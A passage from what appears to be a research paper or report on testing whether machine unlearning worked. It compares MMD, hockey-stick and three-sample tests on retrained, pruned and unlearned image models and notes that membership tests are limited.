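The MMD test always rejected the retrained models, because changing the training procedure changes the distribution of models even when the data are the same. Allowing a small difference, as the hockey-stick test does, did not solve the problem. That test still rejected the models with fewer steps every time, yet it mostly accepted pruned ones. As with API audits, the hypothesis of interest is composite, since it includes every legitimate way of retraining. Ribero and colleagues describe a practical test of that hypothesis as an open problem.

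The last column shows their alternative test. Its null hypothesis is that the unlearned models are at least as close, in MMD, to the retrained models as to the original ones. The test accepted both kinds of retraining and rejected three of the four unlearning techniques. The researchers used simplistic implementations, so the results can't be used to rank the techniques.

Passing the three-sample test does not show that a model has forgotten, because a model could be closer to the retrained group overall and still reveal one of the ten deleted images. A membership test on those images could expose the leak, but even if it found nothing, a stronger attack might still succeed.
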